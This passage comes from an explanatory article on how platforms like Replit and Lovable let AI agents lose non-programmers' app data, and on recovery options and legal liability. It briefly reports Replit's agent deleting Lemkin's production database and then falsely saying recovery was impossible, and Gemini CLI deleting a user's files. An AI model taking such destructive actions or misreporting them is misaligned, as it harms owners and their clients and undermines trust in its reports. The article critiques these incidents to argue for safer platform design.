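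For a non-programmer, the platform has to do what a second person would do elsewhere. Replit's restriction comes closest to Madden's ideal because the agent can't write directly to the production database, however the owner words her request. It would probably have prevented the deletion of Lemkin's data. But an owner on Replit can still lose 3,000 phone numbers by not confirming a rename when the publishing screen asks about it. Lovable's default prevents that mistake in the main chat, but its agent still works in the same database that holds real customers' data. A platform could keep separate databases and also refuse, when the owner publishes, to drop a column that contains data.

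Rows are harder to protect in this way. A platform can forbid dropping columns, since adding a new one nearly always works instead, but it has to allow deleting rows because appointments get cancelled and clients ask a business to remove their details. Prisma 8 can block a delete command that has no condition and would therefore delete every row in a table. The salon's faulty midnight clean-up would pass this check because its command has a condition, which selects appointments dated before today.

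The closest equivalent to keeping the old column is to mark a row as deleted and hide it, then delete it permanently some weeks later. Programmers often build apps this way, and the salon owner could ask her agent to do the same. Neither Replit nor Lovable appears to do this by default. The hidden rows would still be personal data, so the agent would also need a way to erase a client's details immediately when the client asks.

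## Getting data back: versions, checkpoints and backups

When an app deletes rows outright, the owner can recover them only from a copy, and she usually relies on the platform to have made one. The damage depends on how soon she notices, how far back the platform can restore, what the restore discards and whether she knows she can restore at all. The number of deleted rows can matter less than any of these. If she finds her bookings table empty within an hour, she may lose only a booking or two in the recovery, but a few allergy notes that nobody misses for a month may be impossible to recover.

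Companies with technical staff often decide in advance how much data they can accept losing. They call this the recovery point objective, which Supabase's *Database Backups* defines as the amount of data, measured in time, that a business could lose in a disaster. Non-programmers rarely make this decision and get whatever the platform's default settings provide.

### A table wiped during a holiday

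Suppose the salon closes for two weeks in August, while its booking page on Replit keeps taking 40 bookings a day for dates after the break. The bookings table holds 600 appointments. At 9 a.m. on the first day of the break, faulty clean-up code in the app deletes all of them. The page still works, so new bookings go into the empty table.

On Replit, a production database has point-in-time restore from the day it is created. The owner can restore it to any second within the recovery window, which is seven days by default.

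If she notices after three days, she can restore the database to 8:59 on the first morning and get all 600 appointments back. But the restore replaces the whole database, including tables the faulty code never touched, so she loses everything saved since then, including up to 3 × 40 = 120 new bookings. If a client corrected her phone number on the second day, the old number comes back.

The owner can keep the 120 bookings if she exports them first. Replit's agent can read the production data, so it should be able to copy the bookings into a file for her. When she adds them back, some may clash with earlier bookings, because the calendar presumably offered every slot as free while the table was empty.

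If she notices after nine days, she can no longer restore the table to a point before the deletion. The earliest point available is two days after it, when the table held about 80 new bookings and none of the original 600. She still has the 360 bookings made during the holiday, but no record of the other clients who expect an appointment.

She could have changed this outcome in the settings. Every Replit plan offers recovery windows from six hours to seven days, and the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans also offer 28 days. She can also disable point-in-time restore. In September 2026, Replit added scheduled backups, which save a full copy of the production database once a day, but only if the owner turns them on (Replit, 2026).

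| What the owner has | Noticed after 3 days | Noticed after 9 days |
|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time restore, 6 hours | Too late | Too late |
| Point-in-time restore, 7 days (default) | 600 back; 120 newer bookings at risk | Too late |
| Point-in-time restore, 28 days | 600 back; 120 newer bookings at risk | 600 back; 360 newer bookings at risk |
| Daily backups kept for 28 days | About 585 back; 120 newer bookings at risk | About 585 back; 360 newer bookings at risk |

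The daily backup runs near midnight, so it lacks the appointments that clients made between midnight and nine, about 15 if bookings arrive evenly. On Replit's Core plan, neither method reaches back more than seven days, so an owner could not have recovered the 600 appointments after nine days, whatever settings she had chosen.

Longer windows use more storage and so cost more. Replit suggests that a shorter window combined with daily backups is usually cheaper for apps that can manage with one restore point a day. This is reasonable advice for someone who understands the trade-off, but apps with few visitors may not get a backup every day. Replit archives the production database after 24 hours without access and skips the daily backup until someone uses the app again.

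A club's members might open their app only on Saturdays. The data doesn't change between Saturdays, so the missing backups on those days do no harm in themselves. But if something deletes the membership list on a Saturday afternoon, that night's backup will contain the empty list, and the last good backup will be a week old. With seven-day retention, that backup could expire within hours. Point-in-time restore would still recover the list unless the owner had shortened its window to save money.

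In a normal week, the salon's staff would find the empty calendar the next morning. A loss is more likely to go unnoticed for long when the business is closed, or when people seldom look at the missing data, such as gift vouchers or notes about past visits. A seven-day window suits data that people use every day.

### Reverting an app and restoring its data

Owners can also fail to recover data because they use the wrong function. They may not realize that reverting the code, rolling back to a checkpoint and restoring production data are three separate functions rather than one "undo".

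Lovable saves a version of the project after every change, and the owner can go back to an earlier one with a "Revert" button. Reverting restores only the code, so it doesn't undo migrations or changes to records that the agent has made since. Lovable explains this clearly in its guide, but there it also calls version history "your safety net" and promises that "Nothing gets lost along the way". In context, the promise is about changes to the app, which stay in the chat so the owner can reapply them. Someone whose bookings have just disappeared could easily think it covers the bookings too.

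A Replit checkpoint also covers the development database and the agent's memory, but not the production database, so a rollback after a loss can be misleading. The owner clicks "Rollback here", opens the preview and sees a full calendar, because the test bookings have returned. Her published page is still empty, and the time she has left to restore the production data is still running down.

| Function | Code | Test data | Real data |
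|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable's revert | Goes back | No change | No change |
| Replit's checkpoint rollback | Goes back | Goes back | No change |
| Replit's point-in-time restore | No change | No change | Goes back |

The owner needs two of these functions to recover from some losses. If she restores the production database but leaves the faulty clean-up code in place, the code may delete the bookings again the next time it runs. Restoring the production database also brings back a dropped column, but the development database still lacks it, so Replit will presumably propose dropping it again when she next publishes. Replit's advice for returning everything to the same moment is to restore the production database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

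People confused versions with backups before AI agents wrote their apps. Bubble is a platform for building apps visually, without writing code. In *"Revert to a previous version" does not restore data*, a thread on its forum, a user's incorrectly set up workflow had deleted data. Reverting the app brought back the old workflow but not the data. The user asked whether this was by design and was told that it was. Bubble's staff could help to restore data, but they had to do it manually. The thread is undated but must be fairly old, because owners can now restore a database themselves.

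The Bubble user had at least built the workflow, so they had some idea of what had deleted the data. An owner who has only described what she wants to an AI agent may not know that her app consists of code and data, which makes it harder to guess that restoring an earlier version of one leaves the other unchanged.

### Recovering from a bad restore

A restore is itself destructive because it overwrites the database's current contents. On Replit, the owner enters a date and time for a point-in-time restore, and afterwards she can go to an earlier moment but not a later one. If she isn't sure when the bookings disappeared, she should try the latest plausible time first, then go back further if the table is still empty. If she starts with the previous evening, she can't move forward to recover the bookings made that morning.

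Restoring one of Replit's scheduled backups switches the app to the backup's data. The data it replaces isn't deleted, but the owner needs Replit's support staff to get it back.

Zite, another service for building apps, has a design that suits non-programmers better. It shows the owner sample records from the saved version before she restores it, and automatically saves the current database so that she can undo the restore. But it keeps only the latest automatic copy. Suppose she restores to the wrong time, losing 120 new bookings, and then tries again. The second restore creates a new automatic copy, which replaces the one containing the 120 bookings. She could then recover them only if Zite's own point-in-time restore still reached the moment before her first attempt.

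According to Bubble's *Restoring database backups*, an owner can restore one type of data and leave the rest alone. The salon could recover its appointments without losing changes to clients' phone numbers. But the restored records may no longer match the rest, for example if a recovered appointment belongs to a client whose entry someone has since deleted. Bubble recommends exporting the current data first, and makes the owner type "Restore Live" before restoring a live database.

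It can be safer to restore the old data somewhere else. On Supabase's paid plans, an owner can restore a backup into a new project, compare it with the live one and copy back only what is missing. Similarly, to recover a single record, Bubble suggests copying the old data into the development database and moving the record by hand. This method would not put the 120 new bookings at risk. But copying 600 appointments by hand would take the salon owner hours, so she would probably ask the agent to do it and then need to check the result.

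A database restore may also leave out files. Supabase's backups contain information about uploaded files but not the files themselves, so restoring one doesn't bring back a photo that someone has since deleted. The salon's client list could look complete even though every link to a haircut photo was broken. Lovable's built-in backend uses Supabase's open-source software and may have the same gap.

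### Backups on other platforms

Lovable makes backups of its built-in database, and in July 2026 it listed restoring them among the things an owner can do in the Database view. But its main guides to the backend and the database do not state how often Lovable makes backups or how long it keeps them. An owner who wants to know whether she could still restore her data after a nine-day delay has to look in her own project or ask Lovable.

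Owners who connect their own Supabase project have to rely on Supabase's backups instead. It is unclear whether these cover projects on the free plan, because Supabase's own documents conflict. In May 2026, its price list included daily backups only from the Pro plan upwards, at $25 a month. An apparently older version of *Database Backups* also limits them to paid plans, but the April 2026 version states that free projects get them too. Supabase's *Upgrading Project Backup Methods* (2026), a notice of maintenance that starts with free projects, tells customers they will "still get daily backups" as they do now.

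The most likely explanation is that Supabase makes these backups but doesn't normally let free customers use them. This fits a notice by monicakh from 2024 or earlier, in *Will backups be accessible from the dashboard immediately after upgrading*, which told free users that they could access up to seven daily backups once they upgraded, but that Supabase might stop making them. An owner on the free plan who has lost her data should therefore ask about upgrading before she gives up, but she can't count on getting the data back. Supabase recommends that free customers regularly export their data with a command-line tool, but that doesn't help much if they don't use command-line tools.

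The Pro plan keeps seven daily backups, the Team plan 14 and the Enterprise plan up to 30. With daily backups alone, an owner can lose up to 24 hours of data, and her app is unavailable while the restore runs. Point-in-time restore costs extra. The older version of the guide lists it at $100 a month for a seven-day window, four times the price of the Pro plan.

Netlify backs up the database every night and whenever the owner publishes a new version of her site. Backing up at publication is sensible because bad migrations and faulty code tend to be introduced then. As on Lovable, going back to an earlier version of the site does not change the database, so the owner has to decide separately whether to restore a backup.

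How long these copies last depends on the plan. On the free plan, Netlify keeps nightly backups for three days, plus the backup from the most recent publication. If an owner publishes a bad change and then publishes the agent's fix, the second publication replaces the backup made before the bad change, leaving her only the nightly ones. The Personal plan keeps the last three publication backups, so she would lose the backup from before the bad change when she published a third attempted fix. Someone who keeps pasting error messages into the chat and publishing each fix could lose it in an afternoon.

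Smaller services may offer less. InsForge, which provides databases and other backend services, includes automatic daily backups on its paid plans and keeps them for a week. In 2025 Lazy AI, an app builder, did not back up data from test apps, and said only that it might be able to help with production data "in some cases". It told customers to export their data regularly.

### The agent's advice after a loss

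Someone who finds an empty table will probably ask the agent what to do, since the chat is already open. The agent's answer can be badly wrong, as it was when Lemkin was told that his data was gone. Vanlightly, who blogs about software systems, compares Lemkin's case with one in which Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, deleted files belonging to a user called Anurag Gupta. In both cases the agent broke something and then failed to fix it, and Vanlightly argues that people who build agents should focus much more on repair.

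Agents probably give some bad recovery advice because platforms change their recovery functions faster than developers retrain models, though two cases can't show how often this happens. In June 2026, a Replit rollback restored the development database only if the user selected "Database" as an extra option. Replit now restores it automatically. In July, Replit listed 28 days of production history for the Pro and Teams plans. A new database now starts with seven days, and customers on those plans have to choose 28 themselves. An agent relying on July's description could tell a Pro customer who had kept the default that she had plenty of time to recover data lost nine days earlier, when she could no longer restore it.

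A mistaken assurance that lost data can be recovered may be harder to catch than a mistaken claim that it is gone for good. If an agent recommends a checkpoint rollback for missing live data, the rollback will run without an error and the preview will look right. The owner may not realise for days that customers still see an empty page.

Before she changes anything, the owner can use the agent to collect facts. On Replit, it can count the bookings made since the loss and help work out when the old ones disappeared. She should write the answers down outside the chat, because a checkpoint rollback also resets the agent's memory and may remove its record of the change that caused the damage.

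If the agent tells a user that recovery is impossible, she can check by looking in the database settings for a restore function, which takes a minute and changes nothing. Advice to run a restore deserves more caution, because restoring to the wrong point in time can permanently discard data. Asking the platform's support staff first is worthwhile if the recovery window leaves enough time.

### Recovery for owners who cannot read code

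To use most of these functions, the owner needs to know which part of her app has failed and when. A platform could remove much of that burden with automatic backups that the agent can't delete, a restore function that shows what it will discard, an alert when a lot of data disappears, and an export that she can open. Several companies already offer some of these features, but nobody seems to have tested how well non-programmers recover data with them.

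Backups should be on from the start, as Replit's point-in-time restore and Netlify's nightly copies are. They also need to be somewhere the agent can't reach. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. One team at the University of Cambridge keeps its hosting provider's normal backups and also exports its databases on a schedule to storage in a separate project. A platform could do the same for all its customers without asking them to set anything up.

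The owner can delete the backups too, for example by removing her built-in database on Lovable to get a fresh start. In July 2026, Lovable required owners to tick two boxes and type the project's name first, which guards against an accidental click but not a misunderstanding. A waiting period would help more. Replit, for example, keeps a deleted database for seven days. When it introduced this period in October 2025, Replit (2025) promised that customers would soon be able to restore deleted databases without contacting support.

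Before a restore, the platform could show the owner what will change: "This brings back 600 bookings from before 9:00 on Monday and removes 120 made since. Save the 120 first?" It can count both groups because it has the old data and the current data. Zite's preview comes close to this. The platform could also offer to restore the matching code, so that the owner doesn't have to work out that the clean-up feature will otherwise run again. For development checkpoints, Neon described in 2025 how Replit could open an earlier version of an app with its code and data together. That lets a salon owner choose a restore point by looking at the app's calendar, which is much easier than choosing a time from memory.

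An alert would do the most to help an owner notice lost data sooner. Lovable already notifies owners when a database is under heavy load and emails paying customers when their daily usage rises sharply compared with the previous week. Neither notice is designed to catch a deletion, and an empty table usually puts less load on a database. But the Database view already shows roughly how many rows each table has, so Lovable could compare those counts from day to day and email the owner if, say, a tenth of a table's rows disappeared.

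In the holiday example, if the owner read an alert within an hour, only one or two new bookings would be at risk, and the seven-day window would leave plenty of time. She would get a false alarm whenever she deleted old appointments on purpose. The alert would also miss an update that removed a digit from every phone number, because the number of rows would stay the same. To catch that, it would also have to count changed rows.

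Exports protect the owner even if the platform's own backups fail, but only if she can use the file. The full export, one of two kinds Lovable offers, contains the whole database but not stored files. According to Dreamlit (2026), which has its own export tool, restoring it requires command-line database tools. According to Lovable's *Advanced settings* in July 2026, Lovable saved the export in the project's own storage, and owners could not download it after removing the backend. An owner who hadn't downloaded it by then would have lost both the database and the export.

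The other kind is a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. Lovable creates one for each table, so the salon owner could save her appointments every Friday and still know who was coming if the app failed. The file contains only the rows that match her current filters, so if she has just searched for Anna Berg, she may save two clients and believe she has saved 3,000. She has to ask the agent to put the data back, because the Database view has no import button.

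For bookings, she can avoid relying on a weekly habit by asking Lovable to email her each form submission as well as save it. The emails stay in her inbox even if the agent empties the table or she removes the whole database. This requires a paid plan and an email domain that she has set up, and her inbox won't show later changes or cancellations unless the agent adds emails for those too. Like the spreadsheets, the emails are extra copies of her clients' details, and anyone who gets into her email account can read them.

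## Who should prevent the loss and who bears it

Weekly exports and email copies can save a salon's bookings, but only if the owner sets them up. Whether she should have to do this is a separate question from who should pay if the bookings are permanently lost. For example, the platform may be better able to prevent a loss, but only the owner knows how much it harmed her business. People usually assign responsibility to the owner, the platform, or a professional developer who checks the app before launch.

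### The owner

The argument for holding the owner responsible has three premises:

1. She chose to run a live app, and she benefits from it.
2. The platform documented the limits of its agent and its backups.
3. People who take a documented risk for their own benefit should guard against it and bear the cost if it goes wrong.

The salon owner chose to take bookings through an app that an agent wrote, though she could have used a paper diary or an established booking service. She knows better than anyone what the bookings are worth, and if the platform had to pay for every loss, she would have less reason to save a copy on Fridays. Lemkin accepted part of this argument after his database disappeared. TechTarget quotes one of his conclusions as "Accept your new role as QA engineer", meaning the person who tests software before its release.

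Replit's shared responsibility model similarly divides the work between the company and the customer in a table. Replit's agent generates the code, and the customer checks that it is correct and approves sensitive actions. Replit advises treating this approval as "a real review, not a click-through". Replit does take responsibility for backing up the databases it manages.

The claim that documenting a limit is enough is weak when the customer is a non-programmer. Replit tells customers to read the code its agent wrote, especially the parts that handle data, but a non-programmer can't do that. An approval prompt doesn't help much either if she can't tell what she is approving. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" about the shared database, and its doubt seems fair, since Lemkin never suspected that the database was shared.

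Still, an owner can understand some limits without technical knowledge. If the platform tells the owner that it can't recover bookings deleted more than seven days ago, she can judge that risk as well as any programmer. If she then keeps no other copy, she bears much of the responsibility for a loss she discovers nine days after the deletion.

### The platform

The argument for holding the platform responsible starts from what it sells and to whom:

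1. The platform knowingly sells its agent to people who cannot supervise it.
2. Only the platform can change the defaults, such as what the agent can reach and what the system backs up.
3. Whoever profits from a risk and can reduce it most cheaply should do so, and should pay if they don't.

By Lovable's own figures, 80% of the people building on its platform are in non-technical roles. A platform can protect all such users with one change. When Replit separated development databases from production databases, it protected even customers who did not know what a development database was.

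A platform that had to pay for losses would have a strong reason to make such changes. In the earlier invented example, the salon owner's expected loss was $338 a year, more than the $300 that a $25 monthly plan would cost her. Safer defaults cut the expected loss to $68, which the platform could afford to cover.

Better defaults can't prevent every loss, because some begin with the owner's request. Suppose she tells the agent to delete all of last year's appointments and it does, but she later needs them for her tax return. Replit makes a similar point about repairs inside an app, where only the customer knows what "fixed" means. If the platform had to pay for this kind of loss, it would be insuring its customers against their own decisions.

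This is a good objection to making the platform pay for every loss, but a weaker one to making it responsible for prevention. A platform can keep deleted rows for 30 days without knowing whether the owner meant to delete them. It should therefore let her undo a mistaken request, even if it shouldn't have to compensate her for the resulting loss.

### A professional

Landlords in England may paint a flat themselves, but they need a qualified person to inspect the wiring. The argument for a professional review treats apps that hold other people's data in the same way:

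1. Such apps can harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. A developer's review before launch would catch many of the faults that lead to data loss.
3. Neither the owner nor the platform can do this check as well.

After Lemkin's data loss, his firm SaaStr advised companies to use app-building agents for prototypes and non-critical apps, and to keep traditional development practices for business-critical systems until the industry matures. It also wants platforms to add a step where experienced developers check the AI's work before deployment. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organizations should enforce the governance practices that professional developers already know and never rely on AI guardrails alone.

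SaaStr gave this advice while Replit was still moving existing apps to separate databases, so the platform has since dealt with part of the problem. SaaStr's distinction also depends on what is critical to the business. The salon's owner might call the notes on clients' allergies non-critical because the salon could operate for weeks without them, but losing them could harm a client who reacts badly to hair dye.

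A review before launch probably would not catch many of the faults, because the agent keeps changing the app afterwards. A developer who approved the booking page in March would not know about clean-up code the agent added in May. Reviewing every change would be expensive. At half an hour per change and $80 an hour (again, invented figures), reviewing 200 changes a year would cost $8,000, as much as losing the client list once.

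A one-off check of the set-up would be much cheaper. In an hour or two, a developer could find out whether the agent can change live data, how far back the database can be restored and whether a restore works. This check would probably have revealed that Lemkin's preview and published app shared a database. The owner could then call the developer back only for changes that delete or rewrite stored data, but she would depend on the platform to flag them.

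### What the platforms advertise and what they sign

The platforms' marketing suggests that they take care of safety, but their contracts leave most of the risk with the customer. In July 2025, according to TechTarget, Replit's website called the platform "the safest place for vibe coding". In its security documentation, Replit describes redundant systems that protect against data loss. Lovable says its legal terms for enterprise customers provide "enterprise-grade protection".

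Under Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in August, the customer is "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". Lovable accepts no liability for lost customer data unless its own gross negligence or willful misconduct caused the loss. The terms do not commit Lovable to making backups. The salon owner also pays for the credits the agent uses on a faulty change, including one that deletes her bookings, unless the law requires a refund.

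Enterprise customers do not necessarily get better protection for their data. Lovable's *Product Terms* (2026) warrant that the software will substantially match its specifications but disclaim liability for "loss or alteration of data".

Replit's standard terms are stricter. They exclude liability for "any direct, indirect, incidental, special, consequential, or punitive damages" as far as the law allows, according to the September text quoted in *Limitation on all categories of damages* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. A May 2026 clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Personal non-commercial use restriction* (2026), limits the standard service to "personal and non-commercial use" unless otherwise specified. ConductAtlas' *Replit Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of the October text, still lists that limit.

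Replit's business customers come under a separate Commercial Agreement. In the February version, Replit (2026) promises that the platform will work materially as its documentation describes. A salon owner on an ordinary plan may not realize that using her app to take bookings could put her under this agreement.

| | Lovable, standard terms | Replit, standard terms | Replit, Commercial Agreement |
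|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for lost data | Only for gross negligence or willful misconduct | None, as far as the law allows | Direct damages, but not lost profits or interrupted business |
| Most the platform will pay | 12 months' fees, unless the law requires more | Nothing, unless the law requires it | 12 months' fees |
| Where disputes go | Delaware courts | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco |

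If the salon owner pays $25 a month and loses bookings worth $8,000, a cap of 12 months' fees limits her claim to $300. Under Replit's Commercial Agreement, she would at least have an argument if a backup was missing, because Replit's documentation makes Replit responsible for backing up its managed databases. On Lovable, she would first have to show gross negligence or willful misconduct.

Few people would pursue a claim for $300 on their own. Owners with similar losses could normally share the cost of a class action, but Lovable's terms prohibit this. Replit added a ban on class actions and the arbitration requirement on 3 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Arbitration is usually private, so court records would not reliably show how many of Replit's customers have complained about lost data.

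Lemkin had more luck, as Masad promised to refund him "for the trouble" in a post quoted by NDTV. Owners without an audience like his can't count on a refund. Even when they get one, it covers only what they paid, which in Lemkin's case was at least several hundred dollars, and not the value of any lost data.

### The people whose data disappears

The salon's clients didn't choose the agent or the platform, and probably don't know that an AI built the booking page. A client could arrive to find her appointment gone, or be unable to prove that she bought a gift voucher. She has no contract with Lovable or Replit, so she will complain to the salon.

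If the client made her claim against the platform instead of the salon owner, the owner might still have to pay. Lovable's terms require customers to cover the company's losses from claims over the data they provide. Replit requires its business customers to defend it against claims that their use of the platform harmed someone else.

Lovable forbids customers on its standard terms to store "special or sensitive categories of data", and anyone who does so acts at their own risk. A note that a client is allergic to hair dye is probably health data, which belongs in those categories. An owner who keeps the note to protect her client may be breaking her contract without knowing it.

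In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the salon's client some rights. It distinguishes between the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. Lovable's *Data Processing Agreement* makes Lovable the processor and its customer, here the salon, the controller, so the salon has most of the duties towards its clients.

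Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorized disclosure. A deleted client list can therefore be a breach even if no outsider saw it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives accidental deletion as an example of a breach in its guidance.

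Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk. Where appropriate, these include being able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident and testing the measures regularly. Businesses can take cost into account when choosing measures, but small businesses are not exempt. For a salon, this probably means having backups that work, knowing how to restore them and occasionally checking that they contain the right data.

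After a breach, the salon must record what happened. It must also notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the salon must tell the clients too. If the salon restores its appointments within an hour, a record is probably enough. Permanently losing allergy notes is more serious because a client could be hurt.

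A client who suffers damage because the salon broke these rules can claim compensation from the salon. She can also claim from the platform if it failed in its own duties as a processor or acted against the salon's instructions. If the platform's agent deleted records without being asked to, that might count as acting against instructions. The platform would presumably reply that the owner had started the agent with her request, or that she had approved the change.

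### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) comes closest to putting the case for platform responsibility into law. Under the directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product even when people use it online, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive also covers some destroyed or corrupted data, including the cost of restoring it.

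Several of its rules would help a non-programmer:

- When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the needs of the people it is meant for.
- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A contract cannot exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.
- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the person shows that it is likely.

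The platform still has some defences. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. The existence of a better rival product is not enough to prove a defect, so a Lovable customer couldn't win just by pointing to Replit's separate databases.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Each member state has to pass its own law to put the rules into effect, and LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania among those that have. The new rules can also cover older platforms if an update substantially modifies them, but routine updates may not qualify.

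For most owners of business apps, the exclusions are the most important part of the directive. Only natural persons can claim, not companies. To avoid too many lawsuits, the European Parliament and Council also excluded data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately. The salon's bookings are therefore not covered. Its clients' phone numbers and allergy notes probably aren't either, because the salon uses them for its business.

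A woman who used an app-building agent to record her family's history would have a better claim if the agent deleted ten years of her notes. But if she could restore them from a backup at no cost, she would normally have no material loss to claim for. The same would have been true of Lemkin's records, even if they had been private.

The directive could also make a non-programmer the defendant. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product designed, and it covers products supplied in the course of business even if they are free. Suppose someone uses an agent to build a diary app and sells subscriptions to it. If an update deletes subscribers' private entries, they might be able to claim compensation from her. She would then be liable for code she can't read, even if she wasn't at fault. She could try to recover the money from the platform if a defective part of its software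 had caused the loss, but the platform could argue that the part failed because of her instructions.
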